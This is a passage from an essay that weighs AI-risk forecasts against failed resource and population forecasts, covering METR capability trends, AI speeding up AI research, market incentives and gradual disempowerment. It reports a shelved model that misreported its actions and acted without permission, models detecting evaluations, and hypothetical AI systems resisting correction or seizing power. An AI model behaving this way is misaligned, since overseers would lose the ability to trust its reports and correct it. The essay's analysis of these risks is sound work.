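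The fit was impressive. The formula typically missed the 24 estimates by about 7%. Von Foerster and his colleagues calculated that Napoleon, using the evidence he could have had, would have got the date right to within 30 years. The formula also did well for decades after they published it:

| Year | Formula | Actual population |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion |
| 1975 | 3.6 billion | 4.1 billion |
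| 2000 | 6.9 billion | 6.1 billion |
| 2020 | 27 billion | 7.8 billion |

Willms notes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that in 1994, halfway to the date, the population was still ahead of the formula's schedule. But the formula assumed that a larger population grows faster, and that link had begun to weaken in the mid-1960s, according to TechSpot's *A 1960 paper said human population would go infinite next month* (2026). The formula required growth of 1.5% a year in 1960, 3.7% in 2000 and 14% in 2020. Actual growth peaked at a little over 2% in the 1960s and has since fallen to about 1%. The problem was therefore visible in the growth rate decades before it was visible in the total population.

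According to Cohen, the forecast failed because von Foerster "didn't allow for the possibility that people might choose to have fewer children". The formula was bound to fail somehow, since by early 2025 it required population growth of 53% a year, or more than one baby a year for every woman and girl on Earth. Von Foerster presumably knew this. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation*, argues that he never believed in the date and expected society to bring growth under control. The 1960 paper does end by calling for families of just over two children, but the methods it mentions are laws and taxes, and most of the couples who later had smaller families did so without either.

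### Putting AI in the loop

Economists still use equations like von Foerster's. In 1993 Michael Kremer explained the earlier pattern of population growth as a loop in which more people have more ideas, those ideas raise output, and higher output supports more people. The last step stopped working when richer parents began having fewer children. TechSpot reports that adding population figures up to 2023 weakens the relationship Kremer found.

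In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), David Roodman fitted a related equation to estimates of world output going back to 10,000 BCE, and in his best fit output reached infinity around 2047. He took this as a sign that the world economy is less stable than steady growth makes it look, not as a prediction of infinite output. When he added a natural resource that production uses up, the explosion could turn into a collapse, so the same kind of equation can produce either forecast.

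In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), Tom Davidson asked what might repair the broken step. If AI systems can do research, companies can spend their extra output on more chips and run more copies of the systems. More copies produce more ideas, which raise output again. This loop doesn't require people to have more children, because AI systems take their place.

Whether growth explodes depends on how strong the loop is. Write output as Y and suppose that

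dY/dt = c × Y^(1 + b)

Growth is exponential if b is zero and slows down if b is below zero. If b is above zero, output reaches infinity after 1 / (b × g) years, where g is today's growth rate. For an economy growing at 3% a year, that is 33 years if b is 1 and 333 years if b is 0.1. Something the equation leaves out would stop the growth long before then, so the date mainly shows how soon that would have to happen.

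Nobody has measured b for an economy run by AI. It could be zero or less if new ideas become harder to find as fast as machines multiply, or if a step that machines can't do slows the others. The question remains open. In July 2026, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham discussed a new model of it in the *Notes* of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. They asked whether feedback from AI doing AI research could be strong enough to keep progress accelerating.

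The population loop broke when parents stopped using higher incomes to raise more children. This suggests watching the corresponding step for AI, in which companies spend revenue on chips and research. They could stop if investors lose patience or governments forbid it. A company that expects to profit has a stronger reason to keep investing than a couple has to have a fifth child, but von Foerster's critics could have said something equally plausible about couples in 1960.

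### Who is betting on technology?

The two kinds of forecast depend on growth in opposite ways. Resource forecasters predicted that growth would hit a limit and cause a disaster. Meadows and colleagues thought most important minerals would be extremely costly within a century if demand kept growing exponentially, however much technology improved. AI-risk claims assume that growth will continue, at least until machines are far more capable than people. If AI hits a limit soon, the warnings about superhuman machines are wrong.

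The usual lesson from Ehrlich, never to bet against human ingenuity, is a reason to expect capable AI. A sceptic who says AI will run out of training data, chips or electricity is arguing much as Meadows and colleagues did about copper. The sceptic may be right, but needs to explain why these limits won't rise as copper reserves did. *All Exponentials are Eventually S-Curves*, a blog post, argues that any model of growth should include the inputs and how fast they run out. It also concedes that all growth so far looks like a flat line compared with what is physically possible.

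The reserve formula gives the sceptic a better argument than a general appeal to limits. At copper's growth rate of 4.6% a year, a reserve a hundred times larger lasts about 100 years longer. If an input to AI triples every year, a hundredfold increase in supply adds only about four years. Ten more years at that pace would need about 59,000 times as much of the input as today. Someone who expects AI to improve quickly for that long must therefore expect researchers, human or artificial, to get much more out of each chip.

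Von Foerster argued that people had always found ways to feed themselves and would continue to do so, so he doesn't fit the usual picture of a pessimist who underrated technology. He predicted that our great-great-grandchildren wouldn't starve but would "be squeezed to death". He was right about food, where Ehrlich was wrong, but badly wrong about growth. That makes him a closer precedent for the AI forecasters than Ehrlich is. He is only one case, though, and he is famous because his formula was so far off.

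If engineers usually solve hard problems, they may work out how to control AI as well as how to build it. The failure of past pessimism about technology is therefore evidence that powerful AI will be built and, less directly, that it will be safe. How much this changes the chance of catastrophe depends on whether building AI or controlling it is harder, which we can't learn from the resource forecasts.

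### How the AI curves look in late 2026

METR's best-known measure of AI progress is the *time horizon*, the length of task that a system completes about half the time. Task length is rated by how long a skilled person would need. METR (2026) described its original result as a doubling roughly every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Progress since 2024 has been faster. Over two years, the horizon grows by a factor of about 11 if it doubles every seven months, and 64 if it doubles every four.

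People who expected the curve to flatten have done badly so far. In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (2026), Scott Alexander describes a Wharton team that fitted several curves to METR's data early in 2026 and predicted a slowdown. The next model scored well above their curve. Extending the old trend didn't work either. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* describes a forecast that the longest time horizon would rise from about five hours to 24 hours by the end of 2026. Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after the previous record holder, already had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours.

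Some forecasters expect growth to become faster than exponential. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* gives a common reason. Once a system can plan and correct its mistakes well enough to finish a task of several weeks, it may need few new skills for a task of several months. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested for acceleration by fitting different curves, including a straight line and a hyperbola like von Foerster's, and comparing how well each predicted data it hadn't been fitted to. Three of its four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Epoch AI attributed this to reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem before they answer.

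Von Foerster's hyperbolic formula also did well at first. According to TechSpot, it predicted population in the 1960s and 1970s better than ordinary forecasts, which kept coming in too low. As with World3, a good fit while a curve is rising is only weak evidence about when it will turn.

The top of METR's time-horizon curve depends partly on estimates of how long tasks would take people, because as of January 2026 METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 longest tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measurements in November with longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities are still growing exponentially, but that models do worse where success depends on judgment. METR asked models to design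 new tests of AI systems, and its staff judged none of the designs useful.

### Is AI speeding up AI research?

The strongest claims about future growth depend on AI helping to build its successors. Three relevant sets of evidence from autumn 2026 conflict with one another.

The most dramatic example comes from OpenAI. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published the company's record of *pretraining loss*, which measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, before it is trained to solve problems or behave in particular ways. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that this loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast.

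That could mean AI has begun to accelerate its own development. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, gw argues for a simpler explanation, that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated human research at once. If so, the steep part of the curve is a single catch-up, and extending it would repeat the mistake of treating a temporary rate as permanent. As a rough check, spreading the gain from nine months at the faster rate over those months and the two stalled years gives an average of about 0.06 a year. That is still nearly three times the earlier rate, although the stall would have lowered the earlier rate too. A catch-up has to end, so another year of data should help distinguish the two explanations.

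Pretraining loss also misses much of what people care about. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) presents Anthropic's loss curve and notes that it excludes reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. A model could therefore become much more useful without any change in its pretraining loss.

The second set of evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), in which evaluators with access to internal data estimated how fast Anthropic's models were improving. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes the finding: the models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3 times, and the speed-up was probably mostly because of AI.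 Mowshowitz thinks a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems improve their successors with less and less human help, less than a year away. But a speed-up at the bottom of the range would be fairly modest, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR also says much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

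In October, by contrast, Google DeepMind found no significant acceleration at its own lab, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Its internal measure of capability had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Yet in late November The News International reported that Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, had said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains.

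The companies may really differ, but AI can also write most of a company's code without speeding up its research much. Suppose coding takes 30% of a research project's time. Even if AI did all of it instantly, the project would still take 70% as long, so research would go only 1.4 times as fast. To double the speed, AI has to save half of the total time, so it must also help choose experiments and interpret results. Those tasks call for judgment, and METR found that models were still weak at it.

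The scenario AI 2027 depends on this acceleration. In it, AI automates coding in March 2027 and reaches superintelligence by the end of that year. In November 2025 its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, wrote that progress had been somewhat slower than in the scenario and that his guess was now around 2030. A year later, Mowshowitz judged METR's findings about Anthropic to be several months ahead of the scenario. Forecasters have at least moved these dates in both directions in response to evidence, whereas Ehrlich mostly moved his later. But frequent revisions make a forecaster's errors harder to identify, so it's also worth judging the scenario by its original dates, the first important one of which is a few months away.

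### The Pinker and Alexander letters

In September 2026 Scott Alexander challenged the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker to a public debate about AI. Pinker declined and instead offered four written arguments in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026). In the first, he objected to treating intelligence as a single quantity that can be extrapolated from animals to people to machines and on to something close to omniscience. He argued that any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and has to learn about the world by observation and experiment.

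In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) replied that his case doesn't depend on anything so philosophical. He argued that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, that later models will be more intelligent still, and that at some point they will surpass people. He agreed that growth will level off eventually, but said there is no compelling argument that it will do so at any particular point, including just below human ability. He also reminded Pinker that in 2023 Pinker had doubted chatbots would improve exponentially and had noted that they couldn't work out that someone alive in the morning and the evening was alive in the afternoon. By the time of the letters, an OpenAI model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics.

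Alexander is right that Pinker's argument doesn't set a ceiling at the human level. A machine can be uneven, as Pinker says, and still beat people at most of the things that matter. The record of the last few years is also a reason to be cautious about naming a task that AI won't manage. But the mathematical results don't refute Pinker's point about experiments, because a proof doesn't require waiting for cells to grow or for a factory to be built. If research in other fields depends on slow experiments, more intelligence will speed it up less than it speeds up mathematics, which would limit how fast AI changes the world even if AI could keep getting smarter indefinitely.

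The lack of a known ceiling doesn't tell us how long growth will last, either. In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, Alexander proposes a default for people who don't trust any detailed model. If a trend has lasted n years and we know nothing else about it, the chance that it ends within the next x years is

x / (n + x)

He dates the current era of AI to 2019, which makes the trend seven years old. That gives it a 2/9 chance, or 22%, of ending within two years and an even chance of lasting at least another seven. This is a sensible answer to someone who insists that the trend will end right away.

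Von Foerster's curve shows how badly the rule can go wrong. In 1960 the trend had lasted nearly 2,000 years, so the rule would have put the chance of its ending within ten years at about 0.5%. It began to break down within about five. A trend chosen because it broke isn't a fair test of a rule meant to work on average, but it shows why Alexander prefers to understand the process behind a trend when he can. In 1960, the fall in family size in countries that had grown rich would have been a better guide to future population than 2,000 years of totals.

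### From capability to catastrophe

Suppose the AI curves continue. They measure how long a task a model can finish or how well it predicts text, and neither measures what the model would do if nobody could stop it. A resource forecast has less distance to cover. If food really does run out, people starve, and nobody needs a further theory about what the missing food wants. In an AI-risk claim, capability is only the first link in the chain:

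P(catastrophe) = P(very capable AI) × P(catastrophe | very capable AI)

Someone who puts the first factor at 50% and the second at 10% puts the total risk at 5%. A more convincing growth curve could raise the first factor to 100% at most, which would double the total to 10%. To go higher, they would need evidence about the second factor. Sceptics who dispute the curve can't bring the total close to zero unless they are very confident that growth will stop soon.

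Many AI warnings assume that machines will keep improving while people's ability to control them stays about the same, much as the resource forecasts assumed a fixed copper reserve. Suppose people could safely supervise systems eight times as capable as today's, on some agreed scale, and capability doubles every year. If supervision never improves, AI reaches the limit in three years. If the limit itself doubles every two years, AI takes six years to reach it, and if the limit doubles every year, AI never does. The scale is invented, but a real forecast would also need to predict how fast both capability and supervision will improve, and METR's curves cover only capability.

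There is less evidence about the second, and some of it is discouraging. In a study described in METR's *Notes*, Uzay Girit, Kaivu Hariharan and Leni Shor compared 19 tests of whether models behave well with 36 tests of what they can do. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because the setting looked fake or the task looked like a trap. This can make behavior harder to measure as models improve, a problem that rising demand never caused with copper ore.

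## Whether markets correct both dangers

World copper reserves grew after 1970 largely because mining companies could make money by finding more copper. If companies could make money as reliably by making AI safe, the failure of the resource forecasts would be a good reason to doubt the AI warnings. Otherwise, a critic of those warnings has to identify some other protection against the dangers of AI.

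### How a shortage ends

If a big copper mine floods, buyers bid against one another for the remaining copper and the price goes up. Builders start selling their scrap, and telephone companies lay glass fibre instead of copper cable. Ore that was too poor to mine becomes profitable, so mining companies dig it up and explore for more until the price comes down. None of these people has to care about the world's copper supply or even know about the flood. They respond to a *price signal*, a change in price from which buyers and producers learn that something has become scarcer or more plentiful, and the higher price also gives them a financial incentive to respond.

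But a price depends on what buyers can pay, which may be very different from what they need. A family with no money can starve without raising the price of rice. Charitable foundations and governments also paid for much of the plant breeding behind the harvests that proved Ehrlich wrong, so the market did not increase the food supply alone.

### The bet on five metals

The economist Julian Simon trusted this process so much that in 1980 he bet Ehrlich that raw materials would get cheaper. Ehrlich picked $200 worth each of copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten. Simon would pay the difference if the basket cost more than $1,000 in 1990, after adjusting for inflation, and Ehrlich would pay it if the basket cost less. The world's population grew by 800 million in the meantime, according to Marketplace (2025), but all five metals became cheaper. In October 1990, as Reason recounts, Ehrlich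 sent Simon a cheque for $576.07, so the basket had lost about 58% of its value.

Simon had taken the riskier side of the bet. *Better lucky than good*, a later analysis, treats his position as a short sale, in which an investor profits if an asset gets cheaper. Ehrlich could lose at most $1,000, but a surge in metal prices could have cost Simon many times that.

The bet became a standard story in economics textbooks, often as proof that scarcity is nothing to worry about. Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2010), in *Luck or skill?*, checked how much the outcome depended on the dates. They supposed that the two men had made 99 ten-year bets, one starting each year from 1900 to 1998. Ehrlich would have won 61.6% of them, with an average gain of 12.8%. The decade from 1980 was one of his 15 worst, and the decade from 1998 would have been his best.

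These figures are weaker evidence for Ehrlich than they look. A bet that starts in 1980 and one that starts in 1981 share nine of their ten years, and the whole period contains only ten separate decades. If prices were equally likely to rise or fall in each decade, there would be about a 38% chance of Ehrlich winning at least six of the ten. The average gain is misleading too. A price that doubles in one decade and halves in the next ends up where it began, yet the average of a 100% gain and a 50% loss is a 25% gain.

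Over longer periods, the prices have mostly risen and fallen without a lasting trend. Marketplace reports that Oxford researcher Hannah Ritchie found little change in the prices of the five metals over the past century. Kirchner's *The Simon-Ehrlich wager over 124 years* finds that Simon would have been ahead for the first 99 years of a bet made in 1900, but that by 2024 only copper and nickel were cheaper than at the start.

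So Simon was lucky in the decade his bet covered, and the bet doesn't show that metals always get cheaper. But the price mechanism can prevent a collapse without making them cheaper. The world now mines about forty times as much copper as in 1900. If the price is still roughly what it was then, miners and inventors have kept up with the growth in demand.

In 1995 Ehrlich and the climate scientist Stephen Schneider offered Simon a long list of new bets, and he refused them all. According to Bet On It's *Truth Serum*, he objected that they weren't really about human well-being. But the list included carbon dioxide in the air and the ocean fish catch per person. Nobody owns the air or the fish in the open sea, and the price mechanism is much less dependable for things without an owner.

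### Fishing out the cod

Trawlers with radar and sonar reached the cod grounds off Newfoundland in the 1950s and 1960s. The catch peaked in 1968 at 810,000 tons, about three times the record before the big trawlers arrived. By 1992 the northern cod had fallen to about 1% of their historic numbers. Canada closed the fishery, and more than 35,000 people lost their jobs.

To see why a skipper might not hold back, suppose 100 boats share a fishing ground. An extra ton of cod sells for $1,000, but it leaves fewer fish to breed, which costs the fleet $3,000 in later catches. The skipper who takes it keeps the whole $1,000 and bears a hundredth of the later loss, or $30. He takes the fish, everyone else does the same, and together they lose $2,000 on every ton. In general, if a ton sells for v and costs n boats a total of L later, each skipper keeps fishing as long as

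v > L / n

although the fleet as a whole gains only if v > L.

A rising price makes overfishing worse. When cod become scarce, their price goes up, and every skipper has more reason to go out. Buyers may switch to other fish, which helps a little, but a high price can't make the remaining cod breed faster.

If one owner controlled the whole fishery, n would be 1 and the problem would disappear. Canada came close to this in the late 1970s, when it took control of the waters out to 200 nautical miles and foreign trawlers had to leave. Officials then set the total catch, so the final collapse wasn't a pure case of open access. Probe International's *Unnatural Disaster* (2000) blames politics for the collapse and argues that Canada could have avoided it.

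The officials also thought there were more cod than there were. Walters and Maguire (1996), in *Lessons for Stock Assessment from the Northern Cod Collapse*, explain that optimistic assessments can lead people to build too many boats and governments to set quotas too high. A boat's daily catch can hide the decline, because it depends on the boat as well as on the fish:

catch per day = efficiency of the boat × number of fish

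If better equipment doubles the share of the fish that boats catch while overfishing halves the number of fish, the catch stays the same. It isn't certain that this misled the officials. Shelton (2005), in *Did over-reliance on commercial catch rate data precipitate the collapse*, points out that people have drawn lessons from the cod collapse without checking all of them against the data. In any case, the officials had a warning in 1986, when scientists calculated that the quota had to be halved, but the government left it unchanged. In early 1992 it still allowed boats to catch 46% more than they had caught the year before.

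Some biologists first concluded that the cod had died of natural causes. Myers and Cadigan (1994), in *Was an increase in natural mortality responsible for the collapse*, traced that conclusion to an assumption that errors in fish surveys were independent, much like counting 20 related forecasts as 20 separate ones. *Hypotheses for the decline of cod in the North Atlantic* (1996) attributes the decline to fishing and finds that mortality from fishing rose as the stocks collapsed, as we would expect if each skipper gained by continuing to fish.

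The cod case shows that a resource can collapse in a rich country with working markets, even after a correct warning from scientists. But cod is famous because it went so badly, and some countries have rebuilt their fish stocks by enforcing limits.

### Customers, lawsuits and a shelved model

Some market pressure favours safe AI. A company that lets an AI agent handle its accounts wants the agent to stop when told to and to report honestly what it did. If the agent wrecks the accounts, the company may sue the developer and will probably switch to another one. A developer that expects this has a reason to fix such faults before launch, even if that means launching late.

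OpenAI may have reasoned this way in September 2026, when it cancelled the planned October release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra. Zeff (2026) reported in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that the model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help. But it was also less honest about which actions it had taken and more likely to go ahead without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that OpenAI had confirmed the decision.

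Customers would have hated both faults, so the case fits the idea that markets reward control. But it also fits other explanations, such as fear of regulators or real worry among the staff, and we can't tell from the public reports which is right. Zeff also calls it a rare case of a major developer dropping a release over safety.

Market pressure works best on faults that customers run into often. People return cars with bad brakes, and the manufacturer learns from each complaint. Customers could not correct an AI system this way after it had taken control. A model might be honest and obedient in all the work that customers see, and sell very well, but still disobey if it had a chance to seize power. If the everyday faults and the catastrophic one have the same cause, fixing the everyday faults should also help prevent the catastrophic one. If they have different causes, good sales are little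 evidence that the model would not seize power.

### Who pays for a catastrophe

A company can't lose more than it owns. Suppose a release would earn a developer $10 billion but carries a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe that costs the world $100 trillion. The expected harm is 0.1% of $100 trillion, or $100 billion, which is ten times the profit. But if the company is worth $1 trillion, its own expected loss is only $1 billion, and it comes out ahead by releasing. With a profit of G, a chance p of harm H, and a company worth W, an owner who looks only at money will release if

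G > p × (H or W, whichever is smaller)

The numbers are invented, but the gap between H and W exists for any disaster large enough to bankrupt the company. Lawsuits can't close that gap, and if everyone died, no one would be left to file them. Insurance can close it only partly, because no insurer has $100 trillion.

An AI catastrophe would kill executives too, which gives them a reason for caution that a fishing skipper with other job prospects lacks. Competition weakens that reason. If an executive thinks there is a 90% chance that a rival will build the same dangerous system, holding back removes only a tenth of the danger and costs her company the whole profit.

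In September 2026, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic joined other industry leaders in calling for slower AI development, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). These calls may be sincere, though critics may suspect the leading companies of wanting to keep others out. A skipper who keeps fishing can sincerely want a quota for the whole fleet, because he gains if everyone cuts back and loses if only he does.

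AI also has no price that rises with the danger, as the price of copper does when copper becomes scarce. The price of using a model depends on chips, electricity and competition, and it could keep falling as the danger grows.

### Interest rates as an alarm

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, looked for a market signal in real interest rates, which are interest rates minus inflation. If people expect AI to make them much richer, they have less reason to save now and more reason to borrow. They also have less reason to save if they expect AI to kill them. With less lending and more borrowing, real interest rates should rise in both cases.

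In the simplest textbook version, the real interest rate is

r = ρ + θg + h

where ρ measures people's impatience, g is the growth they expect in their spending, θ measures how much less they value extra money as they get richer, and h is the yearly chance that everyone dies. Suppose ρ is 1% and θ is 1. With 2% growth and no risk of extinction, r is 3%. If people expect growth of 20% a year, r rises to 21%. If they expect ordinary growth and a 10% yearly chance of extinction, it rises to 13%.

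When Chow and colleagues first made the argument, in an online post, real rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were low. Their explanation was that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or markets were badly underestimating how soon it would come.

There are good reasons not to rely on the first explanation. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025), a post on an economics blog, argues that "economic growth" isn't a single thing, so expecting more of it needn't raise rates. For example, someone who expects AI to produce an expensive cure for ageing in 2040 has a reason to save for it. People who fear extinction may not borrow heavily either, because someone who thinks she has a 30% chance of dying before a loan is due still has a 70% chance of having to repay it. And a trader who correctly predicts the end of the world profits only if other traders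 come to agree with her while there is still time to spend the money.

Even if interest rates were a reliable signal, they wouldn't correct the danger the way the price of copper helps correct a shortage. Rates would rise whether investors expected AI to be wonderful or fatal, so nobody could tell from them which was coming. Higher rates would make data centers more expensive to finance, which might slow AI down a little, but they wouldn't create a financial reward for making it safe.

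### When the market does the harm

The market helps to cause gradual disempowerment, whereas in a takeover it only fails to prevent the harm. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) starts from the fact that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well today. People steer these institutions on purpose by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. They also influence them without trying, because the institutions cannot run without people. Kulveit and colleagues think this unintended influence may matter more than the deliberate kind, and that people overlook it because they have never had to live without it.

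Workers' pay in the United States has stayed at around 60% of the economy for over a century. If AI can do the work better and more cheaply, a company that keeps its human staff, or has people check every decision, will lose business to one that doesn't. Young people then have less reason to train for jobs they expect to disappear, which leaves fewer skilled people to hire and makes AI even more attractive to employers.

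The market process that averted a copper shortage works just as well on human labour, but there it makes people unnecessary. Because labour is expensive, buyers use less of it, find a substitute and invest in producing more of the substitute.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish *relative* from *absolute* disempowerment. Suppose workers earn 60 in an economy of 100. If the economy grows to 1,000 and their share falls to 6%, they still earn 60 and can buy as much as before, but they have lost most of their say in what the economy produces, which is relative disempowerment. If they spend 20 of their 60 on rent and AI companies bid up the price of land tenfold, rent on the same homes rises to 200, and workers can't afford it however cheap entertainment has become. This is absolute disempowerment, and it looks like what the resource forecasters feared, since people go without land, energy or food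 in a rich economy because others can pay more.

Governments might tax AI profits and pay everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues reply that this would not solve the problem, because people would then depend on a government that no longer depended on them. They compare it to states that are funded by oil and can ignore their citizens. Norway has remained a healthy democracy despite having a great deal of oil, but it was democratic before it found the oil, and its people still work, pay taxes and serve in the army. AI could also replace police and soldiers, who can now refuse an order to fire on a crowd.

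Culture might not correct the danger from AI either. Ideas that ruined the communities that believed them have tended to die out with those communities, but AI systems could keep spreading such ideas even if no one benefits from them.

None of this requires an AI system to rebel. Each company, government and customer only has to do what benefits it at the time, like the skippers. The harm would also be slow enough to watch, and Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking labour's share of the economy, AI's share, and how many major business decisions AI systems make. But some measures could mislead, as a boat's daily catch can. In a simple model the paper illustrates, wages rise at first and then collapse before machines can do everything, so good wages wouldn't prove that workers were safe. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) adds that a gradual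 loss of control has no single event or culprit, which makes it hard to say when to issue a warning.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that scenarios like this one assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If machines remain poor at work that needs judgment, people will keep some bargaining power, and the slide could stop well short of permanent disempowerment. Nobody knows where AI progress will level off, so the objection is a reason to be less sure of the scenario, but hardly to dismiss it.

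Limits on AI would face the same trouble as limits on fishing. The more money a rule costs companies, the more they gain by getting around it, and a country that adopted limits alone could end up weaker than its rivals. Kulveit and colleagues expect such limits to serve mostly as stopgaps and say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process. In one respect, the outlook is worse than it was for the cod fishery. When Canada closed the fishery, it gave the unemployed fishermen income support and retraining. If the scenario is right, governments would have less and less reason to provide such help.

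### Choosing the right resource

The metals are a good comparison for shortages within the AI industry, such as a lack of chips or electricity, and for faults that customers notice and can refuse to pay for. We can learn little from them about either kind of catastrophe. The famines Ehrlich predicted are closer to the metals than to the cod, since farmers could sell whatever extra food they grew. The failure of his prediction is therefore only weak evidence that markets will protect us from AI.

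The cod fishery is the best match for gradual disempowerment. In both cases, people following ordinary incentives cause damage that builds up over years, and the usual measures may look healthy until late. The match is imperfect because the people at risk of disempowerment can still vote.

An AI takeover involves the same bad incentives as overfishing, since the developer gets the profit and everyone shares the risk, but it might come with much less warning. No market price reflected the damage CFCs did to the ozone layer, but governments agreed in 1987 to limit them anyway. It helped that a few companies made most CFCs and could sell substitutes. A few companies also build the most capable AI, but they have no substitute that seems likely to earn as much.

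The ozone layer is therefore a better example than Simon's bet for a critic who thinks people will deal with AI in time. But the ozone warning was correct, and people fixed the problem because they took it seriously.

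## Whether it matters that an AI system can act against its correctors

A CFC molecule in the upper atmosphere destroys ozone in the same way whether or not governments have agreed to ban it. Most of the obstacles in the resource record likewise didn't change in response to people's efforts to overcome them. A copper deposit doesn't sink deeper when telephone companies switch to glass fibre, and a drought doesn't last longer because farmers have bought better seed.

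An *optimizing agent* is a system that chooses actions to advance a goal and switches to others when something gets in the way. If an opponent blocks a chess program's attack on one side of the board, for example, the program looks for an attack on the other side. If a very capable AI system worked like this, an attempt by people to change its goal might be another obstacle for it to get around.

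Some natural dangers adapt to countermeasures, though without foresight. The famine record includes one, stem rust, a fungus that destroys wheat. Borlaug bred varieties that resisted it, but in the late 1990s a strain appeared in Uganda that could infect much of the world's wheat, including varieties that had been safe for decades. Breeders have kept ahead of the fungus so far. It infects wheat in a greenhouse much as it would in a field, so they can learn what a strain does before it reaches farms.

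### Ingenuity on both sides

Julian Simon, who won the bet on five metals, argued in *The Ultimate Resource* (1981) that human ingenuity is the most important resource, because people who run short of something look for a way around the shortage. In the nineteenth century, for example, makers of billiard balls worried about the supply of ivory, and one firm offered a prize for a substitute. The search helped produce celluloid, an early plastic.

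An inventor whose first substitute for ivory cracked could try another, and the problem was no harder the second time. Suppose each attempt at such a problem has a 20% chance of working, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of 20 attempts works is

1 − 0.8^20 ≈ 99%

Now suppose that an opponent learns from each failed attempt and halves the chance that the next one succeeds. The chances are 20%, 10%, 5% and so on, so people have only about a 35% chance of succeeding, however many times they try. Trying repeatedly almost guarantees success against a fixed obstacle, but it hardly helps against this opponent after the first few attempts.

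People learn from failure too. If they improve as fast as their opponent, each attempt still has a 20% chance of success, and they will almost certainly win eventually. The outcome depends on which side learns faster. Copper and ivory can't tell us that, because only the people were learning in those cases. Simon's examples are therefore good evidence that human ingenuity overcomes passive obstacles, but much weaker evidence about a contest with an ingenious opponent.

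Simon might have answered that AI adds to the ultimate resource, since people can use some AI systems to supervise and repair others. This is a good answer if those systems do that work as well as they can, which researchers can test.

The cleverer side also doesn't always win. *Wizards and prophets of AI*, an essay on the quarrel between technological optimists and people who warn of disaster, reduces most of the argument for AI doom to the premise that "the superior intelligence is always in control". But a chess grandmaster can't beat a careful ten-year-old at noughts and crosses, because the child needs only a few simple rules to force a draw. In *Pinker on Alignment and Intelligence*, Hanania introduces an email exchange prompted by his article on diminishing returns to intelligence, the idea that each addition to intelligence achieves less than the one before.

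The board game Go suggests the opposite. In *The Problem*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's case for alarm, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) point out that within a year, AI went from never winning a Go match against the worst human professionals to never losing one to the best. But Go has fixed rules, and both players can see the whole board. An AI system and the supervisors it was working against would both know much less about their positions.

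### When the obstacle was an oil exporter

People have also caused resource shortages on purpose. In October 1973, Arab oil exporters cut production and stopped shipping oil to the United States and some other supporters of Israel. Oil prices roughly quadrupled within months. Importing countries built up emergency stocks, drilled in Alaska and the North Sea, and made cars that used less fuel.

Unlike an ore body, the exporters could see this happening and plan around it. Saudi Arabia's oil minister, Ahmed Zaki Yamani, argued against very high prices because they would encourage customers to find substitutes. Even so, the share of the world's oil produced by OPEC, the exporters' cartel, fell from about half in 1973 to under a third by 1985, and the price collapsed soon afterwards.

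So human ingenuity has beaten a thinking opponent in at least one resource crisis, and the embargo is probably a better example than the metals for someone who wants to use the resource record against takeover claims. But the two sides were about equally clever, and the exporters had weaknesses that an AI system might not share. They needed their customers' money, and cartel members often produced more than they had agreed to.

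Past terrorism and computer crime are a better guide than oil or copper to the *misuse* of AI, in which people use it to attack other people. They give some idea of how often attackers try and how often they fail. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had plenty of money and trained scientists, and it tried to make biological weapons before it attacked the Tokyo subway with nerve gas in 1995. The gas killed more than a dozen people, but the biological attacks are not known to have killed anyone. AI could give attackers skills they used to lack, however, so they may fail less often than they did in the past.

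### Why a machine might resist

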